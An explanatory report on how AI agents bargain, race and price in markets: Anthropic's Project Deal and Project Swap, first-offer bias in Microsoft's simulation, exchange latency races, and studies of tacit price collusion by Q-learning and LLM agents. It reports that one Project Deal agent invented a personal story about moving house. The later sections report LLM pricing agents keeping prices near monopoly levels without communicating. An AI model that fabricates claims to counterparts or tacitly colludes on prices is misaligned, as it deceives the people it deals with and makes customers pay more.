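Most simulations skip the early steps of a real sale, in which an agent has to work out what the person it represents wants and find someone to trade with. Someone selling a bicycle, for example, may have only a vague idea of the lowest price they would accept. Anthropic has run two trials with its own employees that include these steps. Both mainly tested the effect of a capability gap between agents. In the first, each person had one agent, and software picked at random which agent acted next, so neither speed nor extra agents could decide the outcome.

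### A week of classified ads

For Project Deal, Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office in December 2025 and gave each a $100 budget. It paid the budget afterwards as a gift card, adding what the person's agent had earned and subtracting what it had spent. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and the agents then traded on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

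Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, with the same people and the same goods.

| Market | Agents' models | Could participants watch? | Did goods change hands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All Opus 4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | Yes | No |
| C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | No | No |
| D | All Opus 4.5 | No | No |

Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and Haiku 4.5 was its smallest. In the mixed markets, each person had an even chance of getting either model, so some people had Opus in one market and Haiku in the other. Anthropic told participants which market was real, and that the models differed, only after they had answered a survey.

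In market A, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listings. One agent bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3 because its owner had told it to get itself a present. Two others arranged a free day out with an employee's dog, and one of them made up a story about having just moved house. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a person online. The story did no harm, but a made-up claim about the condition of something for sale would have.

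The agents made 782 deals across the four markets. The blogger dgallitelli, who summarised Anthropic's technical appendix, counted 364 of these in the two mixed markets. Market A had 186, which leaves 232 for market D. Market D had the same owners, goods, instructions and model as market A, but its agents made 46 more deals. Chance affects such a market a great deal, so a few striking sales are weak evidence about the models.

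### What the stronger model was worth

Anthropic reports some large price gaps between sales by Opus and Haiku agents. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while a Haiku agent got $35 for the same stone. Opus asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, whereas Haiku asked for $40 and a buyer talked it down. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. In the $65 sale, the buyer's agent, whose owner had asked it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, had already advertised that it had up to $100 to spend and called a bike its last hope. The seller's agent suggested $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled halfway between.

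Anthropic compared the two models across all the deals to find the typical effect. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good. The last column is a rough 95% range, calculated from each estimate and its p-value.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 | +0.8 to +3.3 |
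| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 | −0.2 to +13.5 |
| Price when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Price when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |

The increase in deals is the best-supported result, and it is large compared with the roughly five deals each participant took part in per mixed market. The effect on an item's chance of selling is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The price effects are probably real, but they could be anything from a trivial amount to a quarter of the average price.

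The price estimates come from a regression, a method that separates several influences on one number. This one treats each price as a sum:

price = level for the item + level for the market + s (if the seller has Opus) + b (if the buyer has Opus) + chance

The item's level accounts for whatever stays constant about it, such as its quality, so the regression compares a snowboard's price only with the price of the same snowboard in another market. The market's level accounts for prices running higher in one market than in another. The remaining terms are s, the $2.68 gain for a seller, and b, the $2.45 saving for a buyer. Only the 161 items that sold at least twice provide evidence about the models, because an item that sold once has no second price for comparison. Everyone in markets A and D had Opus, so those markets cannot show a difference between models, but they help establish each item's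 usual price.

Both effects are about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05, which is a fairer comparison for an average effect than the median of $12 that Anthropic uses. Measured against the median, they are more than a fifth. A few expensive items may account for much of the price gap between Opus and Haiku. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, or about $160 in total. If the ruby was one of the 44, its $30 difference makes up nearly a fifth of that total.

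The seller's gain and the buyer's saving almost cancel out, so prices would hardly have changed if everyone in this market had moved to the better model. In the regression, the price is only 23 cents higher when both sides have Opus than when both have Haiku.

### Who traded with whom

Anthropic also reported a much larger gap, which The Decoder repeated. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers, 30% more than the $18.63 they got from Opus buyers. The table compares dgallitelli's averages for all four pairings with the differences that the regression implies.

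| Seller | Buyer | Deals | Average price | Gap from Opus–Opus | Gap implied by the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | 115 | $18.63 | – | – |
| Opus | Haiku | 93 | $24.18 | +$5.55 | +$2.45 |
| Haiku | Opus | 104 | $18.84 | +$0.21 | −$2.68 |
| Haiku | Haiku | 52 | $19.69 | +$1.06 | −$0.23 |

The simple averages suggest that Haiku sellers did slightly better than Opus sellers against Opus buyers. The most likely explanation is that the four pairings traded different goods, which the averages don't adjust for. But an Opus seller may also have an extra advantage over a Haiku buyer. The regression could not detect this because it uses a single estimate of the Opus seller's advantage for both kinds of buyer.

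Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own trading partners, so Anthropic warns that its regression might overstate Opus's bargaining advantage. Suppose an Opus agent selling a lamp replies to three enquiries and finds someone who badly needs one, while a Haiku agent sells the same lamp to the first person who asks. The higher price counts towards Opus's estimated advantage, although Opus found a better customer and may not have haggled any better. The lamp's owner still gets the extra money, but a firm that must buy from a single supplier has no better partner to find, so it should expect a smaller gain than these figures suggest.

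A large part of the Opus advantage seems to have come from finding partners. In the mixed markets, Opus agents were the buyers in 219 deals and Haiku agents in 145, though about equal numbers of people should have had each model. The gap was smaller among sellers, at 208 to 156.

More purchases help an agent's owner only if the goods are worth the money. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, and the figures include this as a completed deal. Anthropic reports how many deals the agents made and at what prices, but does not estimate how buyers and sellers split the surplus. The trial is therefore good evidence of a compute advantage but cannot test for bargaining dominance, which depends on that split.

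### Owners who could not tell

Before revealing which market was real, Anthropic showed participants the results of all four and asked for their opinions. Of the 69 participants, 61 ranked the four outcomes from best to worst and 52 finished the whole survey.

On a seven-point fairness scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. These averages are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem, because the two ends of the scale stood for unfairness to different parties. If those parties were the buyer and the seller, an Opus agent that sold at high prices and bought at low ones would have produced ratings on both sides of 4, which would average about 4.

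The other answers do not have this problem. On another seven-point scale, people rated their satisfaction with individual deals 0.22 points higher when they had Opus, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time (p = 0.378). Of the 28 people who ranked the markets and had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce (p = 0.345).

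With only 28 participants, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to pass the usual 5% threshold. Some may have noticed a difference that the survey was too small to confirm. Even so, the participants saw four outcomes for the same goods, so they were more able to notice a difference than a user who sees only one price.

Some may have seen the difference and not cared. A person who loses about $2.50 on each of six deals is down about $15 in total, and might happily accept that for a more appealing set of purchases. Anthropic's survey cannot distinguish the people who did not care from those who did not notice. Its results do mean that a firm cannot treat customer satisfaction as a sign that its agent bargains well, and 46% of participants said they would pay for a service like this.

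### Asking for a tough negotiator

About 41% of participants wanted their agents to bargain aggressively, according to dgallitelli. One told his agent to lowball at first, while another worried that his colleagues would see him as a haggler. Anthropic had Claude read and sort the interviews, then compared the results.

Items from aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). They also sold for about $6 more. But these sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and once Anthropic adjusted for that, only about $1 of the gap remained (p = 0.275). Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which is also not statistically significant.

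dgallitelli concludes that clever prompting is a placebo. The trial does not support so strong a claim, because people chose their own instructions, whereas Anthropic assigned the models at random. People who ask for an aggressive agent may own different goods or want different things, and the comparison between them and everyone else is looser than the one between Opus and Haiku. The interviews also did two jobs. They set a tone, which seems to have made no difference, and they set an asking price, which may well have. Some of the extra $6 could reflect better goods, but in the simulations, too, sellers who opened high tended to get more. An owner who says "be ruthless" and names a modest price has probably given the agent the less useful half of the instruction.

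### Trading books

Anthropic's *Project Swap*, published in September 2026, was a more controlled sequel. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books to each other and haggled over swaps, so that everyone could get a book they would enjoy. Loupia reports that 201 people took part.

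Because no money changed hands, Anthropic needed another way to judge the trades. It asked each person to rank ten books and had their agent rank the same ten. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. For a typical agent, that is about 27 of the 45 pairs, compared with about 22 or 23 by guessing.

Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for so short a conversation, but it is still a poor basis for trading. If an agent swaps books for ones it ranks higher, and its judgment is right 61% of the time, then out of 100 swaps, 61 would leave the owner better off and 39 worse off, so 39 of the gains would only offset the losses. The real figures are probably somewhat better, because an agent is more likely to be right about two very different books than about two similar ones.

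Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because they had too little information about their owners. The duplicate snowboard in Project Deal was a mistake of the same kind. A better model cannot supply a fact that nobody gave it, although it might ask better questions in the interview. For someone with a cheap agent, another five minutes of interview could help more than upgrading the model.

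Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Loupia gives the main results. Half of the agents had orders to be ruthless, while the other half also had to try to make sure everyone left with a book. The second group was twice as likely to accept a book it ranked lower, but scored only 0.02 points lower than the ruthless agents. Agents on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than agents on Haiku, so the choice of model affected scores six times as much as the choice of instructions.

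This is better evidence about instructions than Project Deal's, because Anthropic set the instructions itself. But it compares only two sets, and both included the order to be ruthless. The gap between a careful strategy and a careless one could be much wider, as it was when people wrote their own prompts for the used-car negotiations.

The scores also depend on Claude's own ranking of the books for each person. Opus got closer to what the agents believed their owners wanted, but those beliefs were often wrong, so some of the 0.12 points may not reflect any benefit to the people who received the books.

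A swap of books can help both sides, as in Bill and Jack's barter, so a higher score need not leave anyone worse off. In Project Deal, every extra dollar the seller got came from the buyer. Opus did better in both settings, but only Project Deal measured its opponents' losses in dollars.

### Colleagues, strangers and shops

The participants in both trials worked for the same company and had little reason to bargain hard with each other. Project Deal's sellers were also volunteers getting rid of things they no longer wanted. Anthropic says that it did not make the market especially competitive, and it expects firms to have other incentives, including to trick agents into revealing secrets. If weaker models fall more often for tricks like the fake system message in the MIT competition, they would lose more among strangers than $2.45 or $2.68 an item. But larger sums would also give owners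 more reason to supervise their agents, so the trials are a poor guide to the size of the gap between stronger and weaker models in a serious negotiation.

All the real exchanges in Project Deal came from market A, where every agent ran on Opus. The goods and the owners' wishes were real, but the comparison between Opus and Haiku rests on deals that no one carried out. This probably did not affect how the agents bargained, though it may have made the survey answers more casual.

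Anthropic made both models, designed the trial and analysed the data. According to dgallitelli, it did not register its analysis in advance or release the dataset. A market that mixes models from several companies could produce a different ranking, because models from different companies divide a surplus differently even when their capability is similar.

Because most online prices are fixed, Practical Ecommerce doubts that a better selling agent would earn shops the premium that Opus got. Where shops do haggle, customers may be worse off than the participants in Project Deal, who could all both buy and sell and were assigned models at random. A retailer is always the seller and can always pay for a strong model, so a shopper with a weak agent would be at a disadvantage on every purchase. By the regression's estimates, the price is $5.13 higher when Opus sells to Haiku than when Haiku sells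 to Opus, a difference of about a quarter of the average price.

Agents sold to the public may have less freedom than these did. Anthropic is considering when an agent should ask its user to confirm a decision, as well as user-signed documents that set out what the agent may do, according to The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times story. A request for confirmation would have stopped the purchase of the second snowboard. It would help much less with a price that is $2.45 too high, because the user would have nothing to compare it with.

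## Does the faster agent win?

Agents in Project Deal took turns at random, so the trial could not show how much speed matters. Most markets have no such rule, and a principal can make its agent faster by using a smaller model, paying for a faster service tier or renting better hardware. Speed decides the outcome where the first valid response wins the trade, but it matters much less where two parties have to agree on terms.

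### Buying agents that take the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents buy meals or home repairs from businesses' agents. A customer's agent might need a restaurant that serves crispy flautas and has outdoor seating and live music. It searches a directory and messages some of the restaurants to ask about menus, prices and amenities. A restaurant's agent can answer in plain text or send a formal proposal listing items and prices. The customer's agent closes the deal by paying for one of the proposals.

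An order that meets all of the customer's requirements is worth twice the average price of the items to them, and any other order is worth nothing. If a meal costs $20 on average, a customer who requires live music and pays $20 gains $20 if the order meets every requirement, but loses $20 if the restaurant has no live music.

*Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's own summary of the research, reports how often agents chose the first, second and third proposals to arrive.

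| Buyer's model | Chose first proposal | Chose second | Chose third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

The least biased result came from GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, and even then it took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the overall advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times. That multiple is very rough, because the rates in the table are all multiples of one fifteenth. Each rate probably comes from about 15 purchases, so one purchase more or less would double or halve the ratio. The direction of the bias is much more certain, because every model that bought anything favored the first proposal.

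In a talk also titled *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal summed up the finding as "Speed beats quality." The experiment does not quite show this, because the researchers do not report that the later proposals were better. If all three proposals were equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first.

Another experiment by Bansal and colleagues suggests that accepting early proposals can reduce customers' gains. When the directory returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers hypothesize that agents with a longer list contacted more unsuitable businesses, received poor proposals early and accepted them. The agents may also have had trouble processing so much text.

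Suppose sellers' prices for the same laptop are spread evenly between $300 and $500. The first offer to arrive costs $400 on average, the best of three costs $350 and the best of ten about $318. A buyer's agent that waits for ten offers instead of taking the first would save the buyer about $82 on average, and the wait might last a minute. A few lines of software could enforce the wait by blocking payment until enough offers have arrived or a time limit has passed. A buyer can therefore remove the advantage of replying first without owning a faster agent.

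Until buyers' agents look beyond the first offer, a seller that always answers first could also raise its price. It could charge $30 for the $20 meal, and a customer's agent would probably accept, since the customer would still gain $10. Speed alone would then give the seller something close to bargaining dominance, though nobody seems to have tested whether agents would pay the premium.

Speed can also conflict with capability, because stronger models usually take longer to reply. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) gives people an AI assistant in a bargaining game with 60-second turns. The assistant runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash because Gemini 2.5 Pro took more than 40 seconds to respond. Flash took 10.55 seconds on average and did only slightly worse in simulations. If a buyer takes the first proposal, a seller using Flash would win the order before a seller using Pro replied.

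### Have newer models learned to wait?

No one appears to have published a rerun of the arrival test with 2026 models. The closest check is Kireyev's *PriceBench* (2026), which gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels. Each model made every choice twice, with the order of the hotels swapped the second time. Five models picked the first hotel at least 88% of the time, whatever it cost. All five were small, with at most eight billion parameters. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, took account of what was on offer, although some still favoured one position.

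Order still matters for larger models. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much extra an AI shopper will pay for a product with a given marketing cue, found a strong bias towards options near the top of the list.

Both studies showed the agent all its options at once, whereas agents in the Microsoft simulation had to decide whether to wait for more offers. Comparing options and deciding whether to wait seem to be separate skills, so a model that compares hotels well may still buy too soon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among identical businesses at different positions in the search results, yet took the first proposal about nine times in ten.

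### A race for a stale price

Stock exchanges provide the best measurements of what speed is worth, because they record when every message arrives. Trading firms post quotes, which are standing offers to buy or sell at a stated price. When news changes what a share is worth, the old quotes are briefly out of date, and other firms race to trade at them before they disappear. Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping.

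Suppose a firm offers to sell 1,000 shares of an index fund at $100.01. The price of a related contract jumps in Chicago, and the fund is now worth $100.05. Six firms, including the seller, see the jump at the same instant. The seller sends a message to cancel its offer, and the other five send orders to buy at $100.01. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buy order arrives first, its sender gains $40 and the seller loses $40.

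If all six firms are equally fast, the quoting firm cancels in time one time in six, so it loses about $33 per jump on average. It has to recover this from ordinary investors. If it sells them 5,000 shares between jumps, it needs to charge about two thirds of a cent more per share.

None of the six firms knew anything the others did not. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that the exchange's rules create the prize for being first. The exchange treats time as continuous and processes orders one by one, so one firm's order has to come first even if all the firms have identical equipment.

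The same reasoning explains why the race continues after everyone gets faster. In the example, each of the five snipers can expect to win $40 one time in six, or about $6.67 per jump. A firm that buys a connection a few millionths of a second quicker wins the $40 every time. Its rivals then buy the same connection, and each is back to $6.67, minus the cost. The prize is still $40, because it depends on how far the price jumped, not how quickly anyone reacted, so firms have the same incentive to buy the next improvement. Budish and colleagues found that competition had raised the speed needed to win such opportunities without making them smaller or rarer. They proposed frequent batch auctions, which would change the rules that create the prize.

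### What the race costs on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data do not show these races, because an order that arrives too late does not appear in the list of quotes. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained the complete message traffic for 350 large British companies over nine weeks in 2015. It included the exchange's replies to firms whose orders or cancellations had failed, so they could see the losers of each race as well as the winner.

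A typical stock among the 100 largest had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume. The average race was worth about £2, and a fifth of races lost the winner money within a second.

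Aquilina and colleagues estimate that these small sums add up to about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Investors pay roughly 0.005%, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. The researchers calculate that trading would cost 17% less without such races.

The top six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses. The three most active had 55% of the wins and 66% of the losses, so fast firms often lost to other fast firms. The gap between the top six and all other firms was wider. Firms outside the top six made only 20% of the trades that picked off old quotes, but had posted 58% of the quotes that other firms picked off. Paying for speed seems to have let a firm join the group that could win races, but not dominate the others in it.

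Slower firms can survive in such a market. In the model behind these estimates, a slow firm that posts a quote loses every race over it, but can charge investors just enough to break even. The fast firms share the profits.

Language models won't join these races soon, because an agent that needs ten seconds to reply is about a million times too slow. But the same logic applies in slower markets whenever an agent leaves a binding offer open. Suppose a wholesaler's agent has offered forty shops laptops at $400 each, and the manufacturer then raises its price to $440. Any shop's agent that reads the announcement first can accept at $400 before the wholesaler's agent withdraws the offer. The wholesaler can protect itself by making its offers expire quickly or by making acceptance subject to confirmation, but requiring confirmation gives up the bargaining power that comes from commitment.

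### Shops that reprice at different speeds

Speed works differently between rival sellers, where it helps by letting a seller react. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the websites of Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. They label the retailers A to E without identifying which is which.

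| Retailer | How often it could change prices | Price for the same product, compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | Within the hour | – |
| B | Within the hour | +6.6% |
| C | Daily | +9.6% |
| D | Weekly | +28% |
| E | Weekly | +33% |

The fast retailers appeared to watch the slow ones. In the three days after D changed a product's price, A changed its own price for that product 13% more often than usual, and B did so 34% more often.

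A small example shows how a gap in speed can raise both shops' prices. Suppose two shops sell the same medicine, and each one's weekly sales depend on both prices (ignoring costs):

boxes sold = 100 − 3 × own price + 2 × rival's price

If both shops set their prices at the same moment and keep them for the week, each does best at $25 and earns $1,875. If one shop still sets its price on Sunday but the other can respond an hour later, the slow shop knows its rival will follow any price change part of the way. It would therefore gain fewer customers by cutting its price, and lose fewer by raising it, than if its rival's price stayed fixed. It charges $28.57, and the fast shop responds with $26.19. The slow shop earns about $1,905 and the fast one about $2,058.

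The fast shop gets most of the benefit, the slow shop gets a little, and their customers pay more. Neither shop has made an agreement or learned to collude. Brown and MacKay fitted a fuller version of this model to the five retailers. Average prices were 5% higher, profits 10% higher, and consumers' gains 4% lower than in a market where all five set prices simultaneously.

In this model the slow shop has no reason to catch up. If it also repriced every hour, both prices would fall back to $25 and its profit to $1,875. Brown and MacKay show that when firms can choose how often to reprice, each prefers a different speed from its rival's, so the difference in speed lasts. On a stock exchange, by contrast, a slow firm gains by buying a faster connection, until its rivals do the same.

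In this model, the side that can still adapt does better, because when the slow shop commits to a high price, its rival can charge more and still be the cheaper of the two. The adaptable side did worse against the stubborn program that accepts nothing less than $150 of a $200 surplus, because the program's demand came out of its share.

The evidence that speed caused the price differences is weaker than the theory. Fast retailers might be cheaper for other reasons, such as lower delivery costs. Brown and MacKay tested the delivery explanation by comparing packs with identical packaging but different numbers of tablets, which separates the cost of the medicine from the cost of shipping. Shipping costs explained little of the price difference. They could not rule out that some retailers have customers who are less sensitive to price.

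Fast repricing also magnifies the effect of a badly chosen rule. Brown and MacKay describe two Amazon sellers of the same book. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each full cycle raised both prices by about 27%, and the book's price reached nearly $24 million.

### How much of this carries over to haggling

When an agent bargains with one counterpart over one deal, it has no rivals to beat by replying faster. In Rubinstein's model the faster side still gets a larger share, but this advantage matters little between software agents, because their principals lose almost nothing by waiting another round.

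Finishing early can even be a sign of a poor result. In *TERMS-Bench*, Doubao 2.0 Pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, closed its deals as a seller in 2.14 rounds on average and scored 0.55 on surplus. GLM 5.1 took 5.03 rounds and Claude Opus 4.6 took 4.39, and both scored at least 0.75. Doubao finished quickly because it made an opening offer and then conceded. These figures count rounds, not seconds, and an agent that replies quickly can still bargain for many rounds, so they do not show that a model loses by computing faster.

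A fast agent might gain more by naming the first price, since final prices tend to follow opening offers. In the haggling tests of *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer than when the seller did. In the simulated markets of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), which had many traders, the first offer posted also pulled the other side's opening offers towards it, even though those agents didn't have to respond to it.

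If either side may speak first, a faster agent can name the price that anchors the rest of the negotiation. But the rules often settle who goes first. A seller who lists a laptop at $500 has named a price before any buyer's agent arrives, however fast that agent is. A fast buyer's agent can still bid before other buyers, though this helps only if the seller's agent is as quick to accept an offer as the buying agents were in the Microsoft simulation.

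Human approval removes most of the remaining advantage of speed. If the buyer has to confirm each purchase on a phone, a seller with a 30-second lead loses it when the buyer takes longer than that to respond, provided the buyer's agent keeps collecting offers in the meantime. If the agent stops at the first offer, the buyer can only approve or reject the fastest seller's offer.

A seller could use a small, fast model to answer every enquiry within a second or two, then switch to a slower, more capable one when a buyer makes a counteroffer. The small model would need strict limits on what it could promise, because a buyer's agent might accept its first proposal before the more capable model had read it.

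## Do AI agents collude on prices, and who gains?

Sellers' pricing agents can keep prices high together without any agreement, even when they all set prices at the same time and none has a speed advantage. The experiments on this are mainly about model capability. Sellers share the gain unevenly, and their customers pay higher prices.

### How two shops can stay at $50

The two medicine shops in the repricing example each sell 100 − 3 × own price + 2 × rival's price boxes a week. When each shop maximizes only this week's profit, the competitive outcome is a price of $25 and a profit of $1,875 each. A single owner of both shops would charge the monopoly price of $50 in each and earn $2,500 from each.

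Two separate owners would struggle to stay at $50, because either can earn more by cutting its price. If shop A drops to $33, it sells 101 boxes and earns $3,333, while shop B sells 16 boxes and earns $800. But suppose both follow a rule of charging $50 until either one cuts its price, then charging $25 for two weeks before going back to $50.

| Week | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
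|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A cuts) | $33 | $50 | $3,333 | $800 |
| 2 (price war) | $25 | $25 | $1,875 | $1,875 |
| 3 (price war) | $25 | $25 | $1,875 | $1,875 |
| 4 (back to normal) | $50 | $50 | $2,500 | $2,500 |

Over the first three weeks A earns $7,083, compared with the $7,500 it would have earned by leaving its price alone. A one-week price war would not deter A, which would still come out $208 ahead. The threat is believable because neither shop can earn more during the war by changing its $25 price on its own.

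Patience matters here as it does in bargaining. If A's owner values money next week at half as much as money this week, the $833 gained by cutting the price outweighs the losses from the price war, and A cuts. Economists call the arrangement that keeps prices high tacit collusion, because the shops communicate only through their prices.

### Programs that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can discover such a rule by themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the profit it expects from each action in each situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, and the action was one of 15 prices, so the table had 3,375 entries. The program started by choosing prices at random, updated one entry after each period, and gradually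 made fewer random choices. Nobody told it how demand worked or that it should cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0% (competitive) to 100% (monopoly). Two sellers reached 70% to 90%, depending on the learning settings. To see why neither seller undercut the other, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one period. The other program cut its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

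When the researchers made the programs short-sighted or took away their memory of past prices, most of the extra profit disappeared, which is good evidence that the punishments held prices up. Economists often reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that rest on such rewards and punishments, since sellers may also charge too much because they have failed to find the most profitable price.

The programs learned very slowly, taking 850,000 periods to settle in a typical setting. That is 97 years at one price change an hour, although prices began to rise much earlier. A firm would also have to accept random prices in the meantime. Critics of this research also argue that competitors could easily exploit such programs. Calvano and colleagues found little room for this after learning ended, but left open whether a rival could exploit a program that was still learning.

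### Language models that avoid price wars

A language model needs no such training period, which removes the strongest practical objection. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents running on GPT-4 into almost the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, along with its notes to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation, and the agents could not send messages.

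In this market the product costs 1.00 to make, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. The researchers compared two sets of instructions that differed by only a few lines. The first repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. With the second set, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the first, prices were higher and the two firms' profits came close to the monopoly level.

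Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether a lower price would sell more, and all of them said yes under both versions, so the difference did not come from what the agents knew. The wording seems to have changed what they worried about, since agents with the first version wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether these notes mattered, the researchers rewound past runs and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars. The next price rose by about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Replacing the notes with a plan to undercut lowered the price by about as much.

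In another small change to the instructions, Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer profit sooner rather than later, which should make collusion harder. Prices still averaged 1.69, and the agents mentioned price wars more often than before.

The evidence that these agents punish price cuts is weaker than in the Q-learning study. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the first version of the instructions lowered its own by about 1 cent in the next period, with smaller cuts after that. An agent with the second version hardly reacted. Both agents may therefore have been avoiding a price war even though neither would have cut its price much in response.

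Buyers can do the same thing. In repeated auctions between two bidders who valued the item equally, competition should leave them almost no profit. Each agent earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction when told that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when told that higher bids win more often.

### Sellers that run different models

Both studies mostly matched identical agents in markets with few sellers and steady demand. Prices stayed above the competitive level in both studies when demand varied randomly and when one firm's product was better than the other's, but Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out many real-world complexities.

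Differences between the sellers matter more. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran agents on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and changed one factor at a time.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one told to maximise immediate profit | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, the other does not | 7% |
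| One language model, one trained Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The language model could not get the Q-learning program to cooperate. It held its price steady to encourage stability, but the Q-learning program kept jumping between prices, and the language model eventually cut its own. Firms could train Q-learning programs in simulation to avoid the long wait, but a program trained that way against other Q-learning programs may not respond well to a different kind of rival.

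The number of sellers is a less reliable protection against high prices. Lee (2026) found in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that four sellers could keep prices very high if they all ran on the right model. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies, with reasoning set as low as possible, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods. In this market, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The middle column uses the same profit scale as the Q-learning study.

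| The four sellers' models | Profit (0% competitive, 100% monopoly) | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| All Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| All DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| All GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers charged so much that they earned less than they would have by competing, and their prices kept drifting. Sellers in four of the 20 all-Gemini markets also charged too much. They opened at 3.00 and stayed there, describing the result as a stable cooperative equilibrium while earning less than half of the competitive profit.

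Mixing models did not generally lower profits. Gemini agents opened at the highest price and stopped their early price cuts at a higher price than the other models did, so the markets they shared with Claude or DeepSeek settled at high prices. Only the market with one agent of each model was clearly less collusive than the average market of identical models. The effects of particular pairings are less certain, because none is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Lee made.

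*Institutional AI* (2026) studies two firms that each choose quantities of two products. They can collude by each leaving one product to the other. According to Lee's summary, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. The two studies give little reason to expect that using models from different companies will be enough to protect customers.

### The seller that follows earns more

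In markets with both Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. The six-cent difference was enough to give the DeepSeek sellers 87% on the profit scale and the Gemini sellers 59%. The gap lasted because, after the first 30 periods, Gemini agents lowered their price only 22% of the time in the period after a rival undercut them.

The same thing happened in every pairing. DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT. Among the three models that settled on a price, the one that did most to raise the market price earned the least. Fish and colleagues saw this with two copies of GPT-4. When one firm's instructions led to higher prices and its rival's instructions mentioned undercutting, the rival earned more.

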